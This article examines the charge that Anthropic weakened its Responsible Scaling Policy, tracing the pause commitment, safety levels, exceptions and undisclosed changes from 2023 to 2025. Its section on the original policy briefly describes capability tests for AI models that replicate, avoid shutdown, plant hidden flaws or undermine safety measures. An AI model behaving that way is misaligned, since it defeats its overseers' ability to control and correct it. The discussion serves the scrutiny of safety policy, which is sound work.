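# The MisAnthropic Statement's charge that Anthropic weakened its safety commitments

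## What does the MisAnthropic Statement say about Anthropic's safety pledges?

*The MisAnthropic Statement* is a three-sentence public declaration against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. It appeared on a dedicated website on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse the company of several things, including having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Most of these pledges are in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic first issued in September 2023 to set out how it would handle catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic has revised the policy many times since.

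### The company, its critics and the policy

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose alongside shareholder returns. It calls itself "an AI safety and research company" on its web pages, including *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Its share offering raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Trading opened on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Critics said the listing would test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success, McQue (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* By then, Anthropic was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

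The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI through research, advocacy and support for people entering the field. Its executive director is Dan Hendrycks.

The RSP is a policy in which Anthropic publishes what it will do about dangers from its own models and undertakes to follow it. Anthropic calls it "a voluntary framework". A company that writes its own rules can usually change them, and Anthropic does so often. Three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026, the last of them version 3.4.

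Policies of this sort rest on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises that if a model turns out to have some dangerous ability, certain protections will be in place before work goes further. A level of ability that calls for stronger protections, such as real help in making biological weapons, is called a capability threshold. The protections that the RSP required before 2026 were meant to stop thieves from copying the model and users from misusing it. Anthropic arranged them in numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2.

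Until 2026, the RSP included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deploying stronger models if the required safeguards were not ready. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, described the idea in plain terms in a quote included in the institute's *anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its ai peers*. If Anthropic believed that its tools' capabilities had outrun its ability to control them, she said, "they would stop building them".

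A unilateral commitment holds whatever other AI developers do, while a competitor-contingent commitment applies only if the company knows that other relevant developers are doing the same. The difference is large in a race, because a pause hurts a company most when its rivals carry on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends in part on its developers being "willing (or required) to hold it back" at signs of trouble. A voluntary policy can address only whether developers are willing to do so, not whether they are required to.

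### Three sentences and their signatories

The MisAnthropic Statement says that Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests, while using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It also says that Anthropic warns of recursively self-improving AI (AI that does the work of building better AI) "yet races to build it first". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and calls for rejecting the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

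The claim about pledges is separate from the claims about racing and lobbying. Anthropic could race and lobby without changing its safety policy, or gut the policy without doing either. Evidence about one claim therefore does not apply to the others, though the MisAnthropic Statement presents them together.

The MisAnthropic Statement explains in a short preamble why it singles out Anthropic. It concedes that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but says Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation commercially and politically. Its complaint about the pledges is therefore about a gap between Anthropic's image and its promises. The statement does not compare the RSP with OpenAI's or Google's policies, and showing that those are even weaker would not answer the complaint.

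On launch day the site listed 92 signatories. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, remarked that they rarely agree on anything about AI, and the list supports this. It includes Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" founded the accelerationist movement e/acc, whose followers want AI built as fast as possible, and Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. The legal scholars include Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard and Katharina Pistor of Columbia. Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and the investor Joseph Jacks of OSS Capital come from the open-source community. The scientists include Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics.

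In *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, Frank (2026) reported about 430 signatures by the evening of Thursday 19 November. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported more than 1,000 by 24 November. Any visitor to the site can sign after confirming an email address, so the later totals measure public support more than expert opinion.

The list of signatories is probably not strong evidence for the claim about the pledges. A signature endorses all three sentences of the statement, so someone who cares only about concentrated power, or only about lobbying, had good reason to sign without ever opening the RSP. Hendrycks's own account of what unites the coalition, which Constantin quotes, is a worry about power: the danger posed by any company that comes to believe "its own dominance is the greater good". The breadth of the coalition is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond one camp, but the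 claim about the pledges has to be supported by documents.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has described its role in the Statement in two ways. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS said it "today joined a rare coalition of prominent figures" in signing. Six days later, in CAIS's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that the Statement "was led by CAIS". Constantin also names CAIS as the organiser, and the contact addresses on the Statement's site belong to CAIS. Both descriptions can be true, since an organisation can gather a coalition and then sign with it, but a journalist who read only the release would have taken CAIS for one signatory among many.

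The Future of Life Institute, a think tank on large-scale risks, also publicised the Statement on the same day. Its chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, both signed the Statement. The institute's companion post, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), quotes the Statement as calling to "curb Anthropic's political influence", but that phrase is not in the published text. It most likely comes from an earlier draft. Second-hand quotations are therefore worth checking against the Statement's site.

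### Which pledges, and when?

The Statement names no document and gives no date. A reader with only the three sentences could not tell which pledges the signatories meant, how many there were, or when and over how long the weakening took place.

CAIS gave the details in its announcement, which makes three charges. One, in Constantin's summary, is that Anthropic "weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause". This is much easier to check than the Statement's own wording because it identifies a document (the RSP), a date (February 2026) and a type of promise (to pause, whatever competitors do).

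CAIS had made the same complaint long before the share offering. An earlier issue of its newsletter, Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, covered the change while it was still recent, under the heading "Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment". That wording is narrower and stronger than November's, which uses the plural "pledges" and says "weakened" instead of "removes". The plural may refer only to the several promises that made up the old pause commitment, or it may also cover earlier revisions of the RSP, between 2023 and 2025, which CAIS's charge about February leaves out.

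The Future of Life Institute goes further than CAIS. Its post says that in 2026 Anthropic abandoned promises to pause unsafe development and also removed "key tripwires" for recursive self-improvement. The tripwire claim is slightly at odds with a passage a few lines earlier, which quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the company "may imminently meet" the RSP's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The policy evidently still contained some marker of that kind in the autumn of 2026. The institute presumably means either that Anthropic removed a different tripwire or that crossing the remaining one no longer forces the company to do very much, but only the policy text can show which.

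The charge thus has two versions. The narrow version is that Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026. The wide version is that it has repeatedly loosened its promises since 2023, with the largest change in February. The narrow version could be true even if the wide one is false. But the word "quietly" might suit the wide version better, since that version covers changes such as a minor edit in 2024, while the February rewrite made the news.

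### Breaking the charge into parts

The second sentence of the Statement packs four claims about pledges together:

- Anthropic had made safety pledges.
- It weakened them.
- It did this quietly.
- It went on using its reputation for safety all the while.

Whether Anthropic made any pledges depends on the wording of the old RSP. "We will pause" binds a company in a way that "we expect to pause" does not, and exceptions can weaken a promise that sounds firm. If Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the text, a defender could also say that it never promised to keep any clause permanently. But people rely on promises as they understand them, and West took the policy to mean that Anthropic would stop building. If the company's leaders described it that way to recruits or legislators, they made a pledge in the ordinary sense, even if the policy allowed amendments.

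Finding out whether Anthropic weakened its pledges requires comparing the versions of its policy. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by posting a redline, a copy that marks each insertion and deletion, next to recent versions on its policy page. People who agree on every changed word may still disagree about whether the result is weaker overall, because a revision can remove a promise to stop and add a duty to publish, as the February rewrite did. Anthropic could also loosen a promise while keeping the same safeguards. Its models would then be no less safe for now, but outsiders would have less to hold it to. Because the MisAnthropic Statement uses the word "pledges", the obligations in the text are the main evidence and the state of the safeguards is secondary.

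The charge can be true even if Anthropic never broke its policy, because a company can comply with every version of its policy and still end up promising less than it did at first.

The claim that Anthropic acted "quietly" is the vaguest of the four. The press reported the February change as it happened. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that the company had dropped its "centerpiece safety pledge", and CAIS's own newsletter followed. That coverage counts against reading "quietly" as "in secret", but the word could also mean that Anthropic described the change as an improvement or published it when attention was elsewhere. Engadget noted that the change came on the same day as reports that the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, was pressing Anthropic to give the military unrestrained access to Claude. The timing alone doesn't prove anything about motive. Evidence of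 when Anthropic had set the publication date would help assess the claim, as would checking whether someone who saw only the announcement could have learned that the pause commitment was gone. The same test applies to each earlier revision, including those that no newspaper covered.

The claim about reputation depends on what Anthropic told people after the change. In September 2026, a departing researcher accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to the RSP, among other things, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. City AM described the RSP as a policy that "sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards". That description is the newspaper's own, and it might fit the old policy better than the new one. The signatories have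 a stronger case if Anthropic's own statements to investors and recruits leave the same impression, and a weaker one, at least regarding investors, if the prospectus explains plainly that the company no longer promises to pause alone. The quality of the safeguards matters too, because a company that benefits from a reputation for safety does little wrong if it has earned it.

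## What did Anthropic's original policy promise to do?

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, committed the company to stop training or releasing stronger models until its protections were ready. Anthropic reworded this pause commitment in version 2.0, on 15 October 2024, and kept the new wording through version 2.2, which was in effect from 14 May 2025 until the rewrite of February 2026. Both wordings had exceptions, and the company's board could amend the policy.

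### The AI Safety Levels

In version 1.0, Anthropic defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic thought such a catastrophe could come from people misusing a model, for example to make a biological weapon, or from a model acting on its own in ways its developers never intended.

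Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for work with dangerous pathogens. Each level described what a model could do and specified two kinds of protection for it. Containment measures mostly guarded against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Deployment measures limited what users could do with the model. Containment measures had to be in place before training, because a dangerous model is worth stealing as soon as it exists, even before release.

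ASL-1 was for harmless systems such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered Claude 2, Anthropic's best model in 2023, and probably its competitors' models. A model at this level might give information about bioweapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful. The ASL-2 protections were mostly things Anthropic already did: publishing a description of each model, enforcing a usage policy, training models to refuse harmful requests, and keeping out opportunistic hackers.

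ASL-3 was much more demanding. A model reached it if access to the model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its weights hard for criminals and terrorists to steal and expensive for states. Before deploying it, the company had to let world-class experts try to extract dangerous help from it, probably for many dozens of hours per topic, and the experts had to fail. In its launch announcement, Anthropic (2023) pointed out that this went further than committing only to run such tests. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

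Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but committed to defining it before training any ASL-3 model. Its early guess was that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in some major area, or might be able to replicate and avoid shutdown in the real world. Anthropic would have to make stealing such a model prohibitively costly, even for states. It would also need an "affirmative case" that the model would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe by itself. The company said such evidence was generally impossible to produce in 2023, so a pause at ASL-4 could have lasted a long time.

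Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) narrowed "ASL" to mean only the protections at each level, and used a separate list of capability thresholds to determine which protections a model needed. By version 2.2 (2025), the list had four thresholds.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 security and deployment protections |
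| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Anthropic expected ASL-4 protections, which it had yet to specify |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that Anthropic had brought the risks from models with goals of their own down to acceptable levels |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case as well |

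Anthropic quantified the AI R&D-5 threshold using effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The company estimated that the effective compute behind the best models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024: 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and threefold from improvements made after training (4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35). A model would cross the threshold if it led to two years of such growth in a single year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35²).

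### From a test to a pause

Under version 1.0, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months in case other improvements had made it more capable. It designed the tests to give a warning while a model still needed about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. The gap between six and four was a safety margin. If a model narrowly avoided triggering the warning, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and would still be 1.5 times short of the dangerous level.

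The draft test for self-replication had five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to build a simple worm that spreads across a test network, and another was to plant a hidden flaw in a small open model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would have set off an alarm.

If a test set off the alarm and the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and carry on training. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and investigate. What happened next depended on the findings:

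- If the test had been too sensitive and the model was nowhere near the next level, Anthropic would write better tests, update the policy and resume.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

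The pause had no minimum length and would end when the protections were ready. A company that prepared early enough would never have to pause. Anthropic wanted it to work this way to give its staff a commercial reason to solve safety problems. So the promise was mainly that the protections would come before the stronger model.

Versions 2.0 to 2.2 kept that order but relied more on judgement. Anthropic now had to make a case that a model was well below each threshold, and if it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed it. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company did this in May 2025, activating its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led work on the 2026 rewrite.

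The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decisions about thresholds and safeguards. Before acting on any decision to proceed, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an outside panel with no financial stake in Anthropic.

### How the pause commitment was worded

Version 1.0 states its main promise in bold type on the second page. Anthropic wrote that following the ASL scheme implied that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of any new model whenever Anthropic's "scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the relevant level. Anthropic used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, whether with more computing power or better algorithms.

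"Commit" is a binding verb, and nothing in the sentence depends on what other developers do. Read alone, the "and/or" could let Anthropic delay a release while it continued training, but the rest of the document mostly rules that out. In a separate list of commitments, Anthropic undertook to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips" its containment measures. Anthropic therefore could not train a model without the necessary containment measures, or release it without the necessary deployment measures. It also wrote that it "will manage our plans and finances to support a pause" if one proved necessary, which suggests that it did not see the pause as purely theoretical.

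The phrase "commit to pause" is missing from the body of version 2.0. At the start of the document, Anthropic described the RSP as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing ..." without measures to keep the risks acceptable. A later section explained what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not supply at once. Version 2.2 has the same text:

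1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "may approve" interim measures that give the same level of assurance but are quicker or simpler to put in place.
2. If interim measures could not do the job, Anthropic "will impose stronger restrictions". It would replace a deployed model with a weaker one, or delete the weights of a model it could not secure.
3. Meanwhile, it would not train other models at least as capable as the one that needed the protections. If a model in training reached that point, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

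The second and third steps are binding because they state what Anthropic "will" do. Under the first, Anthropic "may" use a substitute, but only if it is as good as the original. Anthropic predicted that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary", which doesn't weaken the obligation. A footnote said that ASL-3 security was enough for training to continue, even if the deployment protections were unfinished. Version 1.0 likewise made the training pause depend only on containment.

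Versions 2.0 to 2.2 were weaker about higher levels. The promise in version 1.0 applied to every level, including those Anthropic had yet to define, while the detailed procedure in the later versions mentions only ASL-3. For ASL-4, Anthropic used softer language: "we expect" that certain thresholds will require it, and "we plan to add more information". Anthropic did promise to describe the safeguards for any threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it, but that is a weaker commitment than promising to have them in place. The duty to pause at ASL-4 came from the general promise at the start of the document and from the glossary, which defined required safeguards as measures that "must be implemented when a model reaches a Capability Threshold".

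People who knew the policy well still thought it would force a pause at the higher levels. Karnofsky wrote that if Anthropic had declared a model past CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, the old RSP would have required "a unilateral pause or slowdown". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, said that reaching the higher thresholds would have meant very costly protections "or even a pause".

### The exceptions

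Version 1.0 had an exception for "a situation of extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause imminent global catastrophe. If AI could help defend against such an actor, Anthropic "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". It would loosen them only in consultation with governments, and would explain why in public as far as possible. An ordinary commercial rival with a poor safety record would not have fit Anthropic's example.

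According to a footnote in the same document, Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could do without it, so a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if dangerous information became widely available by other means. But the company refused to count other developers' language models as part of this baseline. It wrote that other models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Its stated reason was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

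In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped both passages and added a footnote, which stayed in place through version 2.2. Anthropic wrote there that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

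This exception was much wider than the old one. It no longer required that the other developer be a bad actor, that catastrophe be imminent, or that Anthropic consult a government first. One commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right*, a 2023 forum post, called the change a reversal, which is slightly too strong because the old footnote was about how to measure risk and did not mention pausing. But Anthropic did accept an argument it had earlier rejected, that danger from other companies' models can excuse some danger from its own.

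The new exception did not apply to a rival that was merely moving fast or that had equivalent safeguards, and it would hardly have helped Anthropic if the company was well ahead of everyone else. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared it to breaking glass in an emergency. He argued that holding back only if every relevant competitor does the same would be a different policy.

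In defense of Anthropic, Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that the RSP had "always" warned that Anthropic might revise away key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. This is a fair description of versions 2.0 to 2.2, but it is hard to reconcile with version 1.0, where the only comparable passage was about actors such as rogue states.

### Who could amend the policy

Under version 1.0, Anthropic's board had to approve any change after consultation with the LTBT, which had no veto. Anthropic also had to publish each update before acting on it. It expected most changes to be "incremental", such as a new safety level or slightly different tests. Anthropic mentioned a substantial loosening only in connection with the extreme emergency.

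From version 2.0 onwards, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them "in consultation with" the trust. Anthropic still had to publish the new text before it took effect, and now also promised to record the differences in a change log. Version 2.0 also dropped the remark about incremental changes without replacing it. The policy's text now let the board change anything, as long as it followed the procedure and made the changes public.

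### What Anthropic told people at the time

In 2023, Anthropic and its staff put the pause near the centre of what they said about the RSP.

In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. It also called the commitments "our current best guess" and said that rapid changes of course would almost certainly be necessary.

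Anthropic was more emphatic with governments. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP" and described the RSP as a set of protocols that "we are unilaterally adopting". The statement mentions no right to drop the policy if others don't follow, and most readers would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was prepared to pause alone. Strictly, though, adopting a policy unilaterally means only adopting it without waiting for anyone else, and a company can do that while keeping such a right.

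Dario Amodei said much the same to an audience that included government representatives at the UK's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023. According to *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said that if a system showed certain dangerous abilities, "we will not deploy it or train more powerful models" until safeguards were in place. He called Anthropic's RSP "a formal directive of its board" and said that missing the policy's deadlines would directly affect the company's ability to keep training models. He also called it a first attempt that was "almost certainly imperfect", and hoped that governments would turn the best parts of such policies into rules with proper oversight. A week before the summit, City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety* had reported Anthropic's statement that all its systems would adhere to the new commitments.

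Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the RSP, was blunter still. In October 2023, he argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that people who wanted a pause in AI development should campaign for policies like Anthropic's, because any sensible pause needs a condition for ending it and an RSP has one built in. He also wrote that governments needed to make such policies compulsory for all AI developers. When someone complained online that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Mowshowitz quotes the exchange at length.

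Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says he heard the same in private. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he recalls Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP "binds them to a mast". According to a comment under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, apparently from the same passage, employees in almost every such conversation called the RSP an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. These are the recollections of one critic of Anthropic about private conversations, but they fit with what Hubinger wrote in public.

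Others doubted the promise from the start. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a blog post written after the summit, credited Anthropic with "something approaching a future responsible deployment policy" but said that no company had a responsible policy on which models to train. In an October 2023 podcast interview, which a commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* transcribed, Amodei said that simply stopping work on the technology "doesn't make much sense to me". He was objecting to a general halt, which is compatible with promising to pause under specific conditions.

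In an interview with Michael Froman while Anthropic's models were at ASL-2, Amodei said of the policy, "I think our commitments have held up pretty well", according to The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

### Is a promise still a pledge if its maker can amend it?

Karnofsky thinks critics have misunderstood what the old RSP was meant to be. He saw the first version as a draft to improve on, and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious one had he known that people would regard any loosening as dishonourable. A voluntary pause was not one of his main goals for such policies. He points to the 2023 post that introduced them, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It suggested that developers could leave themselves room to keep scaling if others were creating unacceptable risks and every other remedy had failed. But he concedes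 that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

His account is good evidence of what he intended, but he did not yet work at Anthropic when it adopted the policy. Hubinger, who did work there then, has taken a position closer to the text. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger maintains that he said only that the RSP drew clear lines, never that they would not move.

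Mowshowitz and Habryka accept that the text allowed amendments, but they say that Anthropic still made a promise, because it used the word "commitment", its staff rebuked people who doubted it, and the company gained support as a result. Habryka thinks that the old RSP was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that a company can still have to answer for breaking a promise it was right to break.

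Even with the amendment clause, Anthropic had to follow the policy until the board changed it, and it could not change the policy in secret. At the very least, the company promised either to pause or to announce beforehand that it had changed the rule. That warning would be useful to outsiders, but it is much weaker than a guarantee that Anthropic would stop, because the board would be most tempted to amend the policy just when a pause was about to become expensive.

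What people could reasonably expect also depends on which version they read. In version 1.0, Anthropic said that most changes would be incremental and mentioned substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency. A reader in 2023 had good reason to expect the pause commitment to survive ordinary competition, and "pledge" is a fair word for it. Anthropic gave readers of version 2.2 more warning, writing in the footnote that a reckless competitor might lead it to lower its safeguards. Even there, it wrote only about responding to a particular danger from someone else and gave no hint that it might drop the pause commitment entirely.

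## Which commitments changed between 2023 and 2025, and was the public told?

Anthropic revised the RSP three times before the February 2026 rewrite: in October 2024 (version 2.0), March 2025 (version 2.1) and May 2025 (version 2.2). It announced most of the changes and gave reasons for them. But in version 2.0 it dropped two promises without mentioning either in the changelog, the list of changes at the back of the policy. Five and a half months later, it admitted to dropping one of them. The changelog in version 2.2 still didn't mention the other.

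Readers could learn about a revision from the changelog or from a shorter notice on Anthropic's policy page. Anthropic promised in version 1.0 to note "any updates" in the document, and from version 2.0 onwards to record "any differences from the prior draft". In May 2026, the policy page offered a redline for version 2.2 but none for versions 2.0 or 2.1, so anyone checking those two had to compare the documents line by line.

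### What Anthropic announced in version 2.0

Version 2.0 was a full rewrite. In its announcement, Anthropic told readers that "as before, we maintain our core commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Several of the rules beneath that commitment became looser, and Anthropic explained these changes in the changelog:

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Anthropic's reason |
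|---|---|---|---|
| Time between full tests | Three months, or sooner if effective compute grew fourfold | Six months, or sooner if effective compute grew fourfold | The shorter deadline made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones |
| Safety margin | Tests that give warning while a model is still about six times short of the danger level | Informal forecasts of how much the model might improve | The science of testing was too immature to support a precise margin |
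| Self-replication | Early signs of the ability require ASL-3 protections | The ability is a "checkpoint" that leads to more tests and faster preparation | At the levels first considered, the ability did not call for ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 protections | A detailed list of measures | General standards, with Anthropic choosing how to meet them | Anthropic could adapt as it learned more |
| Distillation, or copying a model by training another on its outputs | ASL-2 security includes monitoring for it | No longer part of ASL-2 security | Models at ASL-2 were not yet dangerous enough for it to matter |

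The longer interval mattered mainly for improvements made after training, such as better prompting or software that lets a model use tools. These could now build up for six months before Anthropic had to run a full set of tests. A much larger new model would still trigger the tests straight away.

Losing the sixfold margin probably mattered more, because outsiders could no longer ask whether a test met a numerical standard. Version 2.0 left them to ask only whether Anthropic's executives had been right to find a written argument convincing.

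Anthropic disclosed the change to the ASL-3 protections only in general terms. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had required it to keep records of users' exchanges with an ASL-3 model for at least 30 days. In version 2.0 this became "any necessary retention of logs". Anthropic said in the changelog that it had replaced specific measures with broader standards, but it did not list the measures it had replaced.

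*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post with initial reactions to version 2.0, accepted the vaguer protections because the right ones are hard to work out in advance. But it argued that vague standards make the checking procedure very important, and that Anthropic's procedure was little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. It said a more ambitious policy would have brought in strong outside auditors. The post also praised Anthropic for publishing its plans for ASL-3, though they were not binding.

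Other parts of version 2.0 were stricter than before:

- Anthropic added the threshold for AI that can do AI research, which version 1.0 had mentioned only in its speculation about ASL-4.
- It promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures.
- It would tell the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protections.
- It would protect employees who reported breaches of the policy, and would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic had come under criticism that July for severance agreements with secret clauses of this kind.
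- It would measure the danger from weapons-related knowledge against what people could find online in 2023, so a model's safety level could no longer fall as dangerous information spread.

The new burden of proof was stricter too, and it was why Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

### The failures Anthropic admitted

When it published version 2.0, Anthropic also listed four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0:

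- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the sample tasks in its self-replication test without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required it to do.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.
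- In one subject area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, and relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The missing techniques were the most serious, because a model tested without them can look less capable than it is, and the whole policy depended on spotting dangerous abilities in time. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated any model, and said it had begun to track such gaps.

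Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the list. Version 1.0 required the Responsible Scaling Officer to report failures to the board and the LTBT, but it did not require Anthropic to tell the public.

In three of the four cases, though, Anthropic also changed the rule it had missed. It doubled the interval between tests, stopped naming particular test tasks in the policy, and dropped the sixfold margin. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it had to track its own compliance better. The case for flexibility is fairly good for the margin, which Anthropic said it had no reliable way to measure. It is weaker for the interval. Rushed tests may well be worse, but missing a deadline by three days is little evidence that the deadline was unworkable.

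### Two promises that disappeared

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, has made the most detailed case that the company loosened its policy without admitting it. He says Anthropic removed two promises in version 2.0 without any announcement: to define each safety level before training models at the level below, and to plan for a pause. He also criticises the change to insider security in version 2.2, mainly for its timing. He believes Anthropic treats the RSP more as a way of communicating than as rules it would follow when they became inconvenient. He also cites unnamed people familiar with the leadership's thinking, whose accounts outsiders cannot check, though the three policy changes are much easier to verify.

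In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to keep its safety evaluations one level ahead of its models: "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models." Likewise, it would define ASL-5 evaluations before training ASL-4 models, and so on. That way, if Anthropic was about to train a model that might be more dangerous than it expected, it would already know what the next level of danger looked like and how to test for it.

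In version 2.0, Anthropic wrote only that it was working on the ASL-4 thresholds and would add them to the policy. It also promised to check any model that needed ASL-3 protections against those "forthcoming" thresholds before deploying it. Anthropic had moved the deadline from before training to before deployment and dropped the general rule covering ASL-5 and beyond. Samin's claim that Anthropic removed the commitment is slightly too strong, because a weaker version remained for ASL-4.

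The charge about disclosure is correct. In the closest changelog entry, Anthropic explained that it would no longer use "prespecified evaluations" to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Readers could not have learned from that entry that Anthropic had moved the deadline for defining ASL-4.

Anthropic's other promise, to manage its plans and finances to support a pause, had its own heading in version 1.0. It also covered a long delay between training a model and releasing it, which Anthropic would use to build the missing protections while its partners kept access to existing models.

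Version 2.0 has no equivalent of the earlier promise to make sure Anthropic could pay for a pause in training. Anthropic did promise in version 2.0 to prepare procedures for pausing and to run exercises, but version 1.0 already had a separate promise to document and test such procedures. Version 2.0 added only a line about setting "expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. The duty to pause remained in the policy, but a company that has not budgeted for a pause has a stronger reason to avoid one. There is no public evidence of how much financial planning Anthropic had done under the old promise, so the practical loss may have been small.

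Samin's charge holds up fully here. In the changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had made "a number of changes" to its procedural commitments and gave examples, most of them additions. It did not mention the financial promise there or in the later changelogs in versions 2.1 and 2.2.

The version 2.0 changelog also has no entry for the new footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a reckless competitor got ahead. Samin doesn't list this omission, which may be more important than the ones listed.

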